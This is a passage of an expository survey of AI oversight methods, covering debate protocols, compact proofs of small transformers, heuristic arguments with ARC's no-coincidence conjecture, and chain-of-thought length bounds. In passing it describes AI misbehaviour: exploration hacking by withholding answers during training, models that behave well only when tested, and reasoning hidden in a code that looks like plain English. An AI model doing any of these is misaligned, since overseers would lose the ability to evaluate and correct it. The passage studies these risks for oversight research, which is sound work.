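5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round, where the stakes are higher. In the last round a person judges the claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

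The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. Bob gives the claim that RSA-2048 is prime a probability of 0. If he has no reason to favour any of Alice's ten ranges, he says that exactly one of them contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. Each range then has a 90% probability of containing no factor, but the probability that all ten contain none is 0, which agrees with his first estimate.

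Alice can now choose any range, but she can't tell whether 90% is too high or too low for it. If she divides it into ten again, Bob gives each smaller range a 99% probability of containing no factor. Alice knows no more than Bob about where the factor is, so her expected gain is zero.

### Why the argument must be stable

Bob could use the same trick against a correct argument. Suppose Alice has a valid proof with 1,000 steps. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that he doesn't know which. He gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 99.9%. These estimates are consistent. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but he is off by only 0.1 percentage points on any step Alice chooses.

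Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise an honest Alice a reward only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in Bob's probability for each subclaim leads to an error of at most ρε in the resulting probability for the main claim. The 1,000-step proof has ρ = 1,000. Li and colleagues calculate ρ = 4 for a claim that is true if most published papers support it, in the case where two-thirds of them do.

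Suppose Bob misjudges a true claim by 0.8 in a debate where the stakes grow by a factor of ρ = 4 each round. Either his probabilities contradict each other or he is off by at least 0.2 on some subclaim, which Alice can choose for the next round. He can keep shrinking his error by a factor of 4, but the stakes grow just as fast, so he gains nothing by putting off the contradiction, and the debate must eventually end in a human verdict.

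After d rounds, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does, if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim in it. If Alice often answers wrongly, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward lower, even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Suppose that Alice's honest argument is unstable on at most 1% of questions, and that it contains a subclaim she can't answer on at most 1%. If both debaters then play close enough to their best strategies, with Bob adapting to Alice's, she answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly. This guarantee applies to the average over many questions, and the judge may still be unable to tell who is right in a particular debate.

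### The computing power Bob needs

The strategy that Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct for Bob is a circuit that can consult Alice at every gate. Its size is at most proportional to

q × 2³ᑫ × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question and η is the extra reward a dishonest Alice might still obtain. The factor 2³ᑫ arises because Bob has to assign a probability to each of the 2ᑫ possible combinations of true and false subclaims.

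Lying is unprofitable only if η is smaller than the honest reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). With ten subclaims, five rounds and ρ = 4, the bound exceeds 10¹⁸ before multiplying by n. The complete tree has only 100,000 claims at the bottom, so writing it out would take much less work. As debates get deeper, the bound grows more slowly than the tree only if ρ² is less than the number of subclaims. This is only an upper bound, so the circuit may be smaller in practice, but the theorem does not establish any saving for debates of this size.

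The proof also gives no practical way to find Bob's strategy. The construction starts with equal probabilities for all combinations. Whenever Alice could distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, it adjusts them to reduce the difference. The number of adjustments is limited, which keeps the final circuit small, but choosing each adjustment requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute.

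The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks exponential time is probably necessary in general. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems written for the original version of the protocol, includes proving this or finding natural assumptions under which a faster method exists. Another problem on the list is whether the debate can work if Bob has less computing power. Training might find a good strategy for Bob without following the proof's construction, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

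### Evidence that is not independent

Supporting each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a vote can make an argument more stable. If the errors are independent, they are unlikely to overturn a large majority. But the protocol does not check independence. An AI system could cite ten articles that all use the same faulty data, so a single error would affect every vote. AISI asks how people could detect such connections, and whether a debate could also settle whether pieces of evidence are independent.

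An argument with plenty of evidence may still contain an unstable step. For example, an AI system has to interpret the question before it gathers evidence, and a misinterpretation can make all the evidence irrelevant. AISI notes that the theorems treat such steps as known to everyone, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

Errors that human judges share also remain a problem. Alice could steer the debate towards claims that people consistently misjudge, and Bob would then lose by giving the correct probability. Another problem is exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best answers so that training can't reinforce them.

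AISI also wants to restore counterarguments, which the original form of debate allowed. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can express doubt only through probabilities, so he cannot explain a good objection to the judge even if he knows one.

### Choosing a subclaim at random

In October 2026 Li and colleagues showed that stable arguments don't require such elaborate estimates. In their protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these statements. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues with it.

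Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has about a 26% chance of picking one of those errors at random, even if he has read none of the papers. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it might be just 2%. The rules therefore prevent her from relying on such a narrow majority.

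Over d levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this bound is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching it. If every claim depends on 99 others, the full tree has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom level. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each question, and each debater's honest strategy works whatever the other does.

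However, an honest Alice still has to know the answers to her subclaims, and the protocol does not help with proofs. If the 1,000-step proof contains a single error, checking one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Li and colleagues proved a lower bound for black-box human judgement, which applies here as long as the judgements in the tree are separate questions. Any improvement would therefore have to use further structure in those judgements.

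Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit mathematical subclaims as formal proofs for Lean to check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would cover many scientific arguments, but not a long chain of informal reasoning in which every step matters and none has a formal statement.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims by majority vote over several checks.

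The estimator was trained after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' verdicts. The prover was trained after every fifth batch, with rewards for finding errors in the estimator's probabilities and for reaching correct answers. Neither improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward was mostly negative and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters also showed no clear progress, even though the largest was trained for 120 rounds over four days.

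In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%. Guan and Hou conclude that a protocol can reward honesty in theory while ordinary training never reaches the honest strategy. They regard this mismatch between theory and training as structural rather than a result of the models' size.

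The experiment does not establish that. All three models were tiny by the standards of 2026, and a prover that can't write a coherent argument gives the estimator little to learn from. Guan and Hou also kept the debates short and planted no hidden flaws, so they did not test obfuscated arguments directly. They trained the estimator on verdicts about the subclaims themselves, which are unavailable when a subclaim is too hard for anyone to judge.

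## Proving what a trained network does

Proof checkers and debates both start from an argument that an AI system has written. But a neural network reaches most of its answers by calculating with learned numbers, called weights, and produces no written argument for them. A computer can replay a record of one such calculation, but the record covers only one input, and an overseer usually wants to know how the network behaves on untried inputs.

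A claim such as "this network answers at least 95% of possible questions correctly" is a precise mathematical statement, so it can have a proof. If the number of possible inputs is finite, one way to prove it is to run the network on every input, but researchers have looked for shorter proofs.

### Guarantees for a very small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network started training from different random weights. Each has about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information about the numbers in the list. On average, the networks answered correctly for 99.92% of the approximately 16.8 million possible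 lists.

To prove that a network's accuracy is at least some figure, Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates the figure from the weights. A general argument shows that, for any network of this design, the program's output never exceeds the true accuracy. The rest of the proof is a record of the program's run on one network. Since the general argument is short, the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A program that always outputs 0 gives a very short proof, which is valid but tells us nothing useful about the accuracy. Running the network on all 16.8 million input lists gives the exact accuracy, but takes about 140 trillion operations.

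Shorter proofs use knowledge of how the network works. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1, regardless of their order, and copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. The largest number therefore dominates the output.

One proof uses the fact that the head takes an average. For the list 7, 50, 23, 12, the proof considers simpler lists with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number from the original, such as 7, 50, 7, 12. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original list. The program therefore needs to consider only lists with at most three different numbers. It also assumes the worst possible order and calculates shared quantities only once.

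The other 100 strategies don't go through every combination of three numbers. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the list contains whichever of them does the most harm. If the network might fail in that case, the program counts every list in the group as a failure. Many of these strategies also replace tables of weights with simpler approximations. The table shows average results for the 151 networks, using the best of the fast strategies.

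| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Time at one operation a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 4.5 million years |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 13 months |
| Faster approximation | 2 million | 70.2% | 24 days |

Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies and tested the approach on 604 more networks with lists of other lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but better knowledge of the network could partly make up for this.

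Suppose a total has two parts, which both depend on some number y. When y is 1, the parts are 0 and 10, and when y is 2, they are 10 and 0, so the total is always 10. A program that saves time by finding the minimum of each part separately gets a total of 0, because it uses y = 1 for the first part and y = 2 for the second. If we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can add its average for each y to the first part before looking for minimums. Without this step, the guarantee from the fastest proofs falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, for about the same amount of computation.

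### Errors that multiply

The network's attention pattern comes from multiplying several tables of weights together. The product is very close to a simple pattern, so replacing it with that pattern causes only a small error. An even shorter proof would simplify each table separately and avoid the multiplication, but it would have to assume that the errors in the tables combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

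The actual errors stay small, but the researchers could show this only by carrying out the multiplication. They suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand of why such errors don't build up.

The error bound can grow quickly with the number of layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the basic calculation. If the error entering a layer is at most ε, the layer magnifies differences by a factor of at most K, and approximating the layer adds an error of at most δ, the error leaving it is at most Kε + δ. With K = 3 and δ = 0.001, the bound after 20 layers is about 1.7 million, even if the actual error is negligible.

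Other work has improved the proofs without removing this problem. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. A more complete explanation of the mechanism led to shorter proofs that guaranteed higher accuracy for the networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aimed to bound the behaviour of one part of a network in time proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, whereas running every input through it takes time proportional to their product.

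These proofs required people to work out each network's mechanism by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* replaces that step with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all layers at once as a combination of "features". A general recipe turns the crosscoder into a proof. At each neuron, the recipe keeps only the feature with the strongest effect and treats the effects of all the others as error.

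The experiments used a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple English stories. The recipe gave a meaningful bound for a single layer of one type, but the errors were too large to give one for the whole model. Training the crosscoder differently raised the strongest feature's average share of the influence on a neuron from 30% to 80%, but made the crosscoder's descriptions of the model's activity about 20% less accurate. This reduces the error, but not enough to give a guarantee for even this small model.

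### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way forward is to stop assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, had already proposed replacing proofs with heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument assumes that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. A computer can process the argument, but new information can overturn its conclusion, unlike that of a valid proof.

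The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an AI model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find that out, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. If someone then discovers that the first two conditions always occur together, they can raise the estimate to 10⁻¹².

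These arguments are not allowed to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a program takes 20-bit inputs, a heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. A statistician would guess that it nearly always outputs 1. ARC's method would correct the estimate only for the 100 tested inputs, which raises it to 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. Raising the estimate to 1 would require an explanation of why the program outputs 1 on all the other inputs.

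Training may have shaped an AI model to look good whenever people test it, though this would seem strange in an ordinary program. If so, the model's good behaviour on tests is poor evidence of how it behaves on the inputs where good behaviour matters most.

The Alignment Research Center expects that explanations of real networks could be as long as the networks' lists of weights and just as hard for people to read. An overseer would give the explanation to an algorithm and trust the resulting estimate. This resembles trusting a proof checker, except that a sound checker never accepts a false statement, while a heuristic estimate can be wrong even if the algorithm works as intended.

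### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan depends on the belief that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. This is Gowers's principle about coincidences, which DeDeo examined in mathematics. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give two different inputs the same output.

Let C be a reversible circuit whose inputs and outputs have 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, which reads a circuit C and a text π, such that:

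- for every C with property P, some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

One suitable kind of random circuit has n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly chosen bits and applies one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits, also chosen at random.

Property P would be a coincidence in a circuit that behaves randomly. With n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. But a circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns the ten final zeros into ones. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with property P has some structure that a short text can describe well enough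 for V to accept the circuit.

The conjecture is a much weaker claim than NP = coNP. The two would be equivalent if V had to reject every circuit without property P, because π would then be a proof in Cook and Reckhow's sense, and recognising property P is at least as hard as recognising contradictions. Given any circuit D that reads n bits and outputs a single bit, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and flips every bit of z unless D(x) = 1. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1.

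The 99% condition lets V make mistakes about unusual circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the remaining 2n with no visible pattern. Only about one output ending in n zeros is expected, so the circuit has a roughly 37% chance of having property P by chance. V must accept the circuits that have P, and there may be no short way to tell them from the others. V can accept every circuit of this kind, whether or not it has P, because circuits that leave n bits unchanged are very rare.

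The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated the conjecture in 2023 and by November 2026 had announced neither a proof nor a refutation. ARC's researchers think that if the conjecture is true, it probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have property P by chance. They acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture would imply much stronger versions of itself.

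Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They needed random networks that give nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs, so that a surprising pattern in the outputs would need an explanation. They showed that this requires the function each neuron applies to its input to average to zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, has a positive average, but subtracting about 0.4 from its output brings the average to about zero. In their version, the surprising property is that no input in a given set makes all of the network's outputs negative. They argue that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

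### From random networks to frontier models

ARC now has a method that can estimate the average output of some random networks without running them on any inputs (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate approximate averages and correlations for the neurons in each layer in turn.

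In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons (about 330,000 weights), the method's squared error was 10 to 100 times smaller than that of random sampling with the same amount of computation. The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. It estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,700 random samples, which would usually contain no such event.

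The most detailed version that Wu and colleagues tested did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. Their guarantees also cover only networks with random weights, but an overseer needs estimates for trained ones. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve these methods, calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

There are some reasons to think the approach could still work on frontier models. Training adds structure to a network, and structure lets an estimate beat sampling. The Alignment Research Center also hopes to build the explanation during training, using no more compute than the training itself. Even doubling the cost of a frontier model would be well worth it for reliable estimates of catastrophic risk. Human reading speed would not limit the explanation's length, because people do not need to understand it.

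But nobody has shown how to find such an explanation for a large trained network. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from 2026, says the group does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type". It also describes an obstacle from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs. If a network's weights hid its mechanism in the same way, studying them after training would be hopeless, even if a short explanation existed. ARC therefore wants to record the structure as training creates it.

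David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for more than a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of the agenda. One problem is deciding which parts of a model's behaviour to explain when effort is limited. He thinks solving this problem is crucial for explaining anything interesting, but that doing so "seems extremely hard".

In early 2026 ARC released a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights as a challenge to other researchers. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, the largest one ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. Frontier models have many billions of weights. Even a perfect method would need a mathematical description of the inputs a model will receive and of what counts as a catastrophe, and ARC has spent little time on either.

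The sceptics have the stronger case for now, because the supporters' main argument is still a conjecture. But results about what people can understand do not determine what an algorithm could estimate. As the random networks show, an algorithm can sometimes estimate a network's behaviour well without any human-readable account of it.

### The reasoning a model writes down

A language model often writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers, and an overseer can read these steps more easily than the model's weights. Theorists have recently proved that this chain must be long for some tasks, though *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few such lower bounds on its length are known.

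*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies simplified transformers in which each attention head reads only one position at a time. To decide whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones, such a transformer needs a chain of thought with length at least proportional to n. About n tokens are enough, because it can go through the string and write after each bit whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. Multiplying two numbers and finding the median of a list also require chains at least proportional to the length of the input.

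The bound is higher for deciding whether one point can be reached from another by following arrows in a graph without loops. With V points and E arrows, the chain's length must be at least proportional to E log V. For 1,000 points and 10,000 arrows, that is about 100,000 tokens, ignoring the constant factor.

These bounds concern how much the transformer must write to solve the problem, not how much a person must read to check the answer. If there is a path, the model can list it afterwards, and a person has at most 999 arrows to look up. If there is no path, the model can list every point reachable from the start. The person then checks that the list contains the start but not the target, and that none of the 10,000 arrows leads from a listed point to an unlisted one. Both checks are much shorter than the chain. On other tasks the check could be longer than the computation, for example when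 a model detects a pattern immediately but a checkable justification would be very long.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on how accurate a transformer can be without the content of its chain, regardless of how it was trained. If a chain raises accuracy above these limits, its tokens must build on one another through a number of steps that grows with input length. In tests on a problem of this kind, reasoning models lost their advantage when they could not use their chains, and chains of a fixed maximum length helped less as the problems got longer.

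On such tasks, then, the model needs the content of its chain to do better. However, the theorem does not show that the model uses the words with their usual meanings. A model could store intermediate results in a private code that looks like ordinary English, and an overseer would have to study the weights to discover this.
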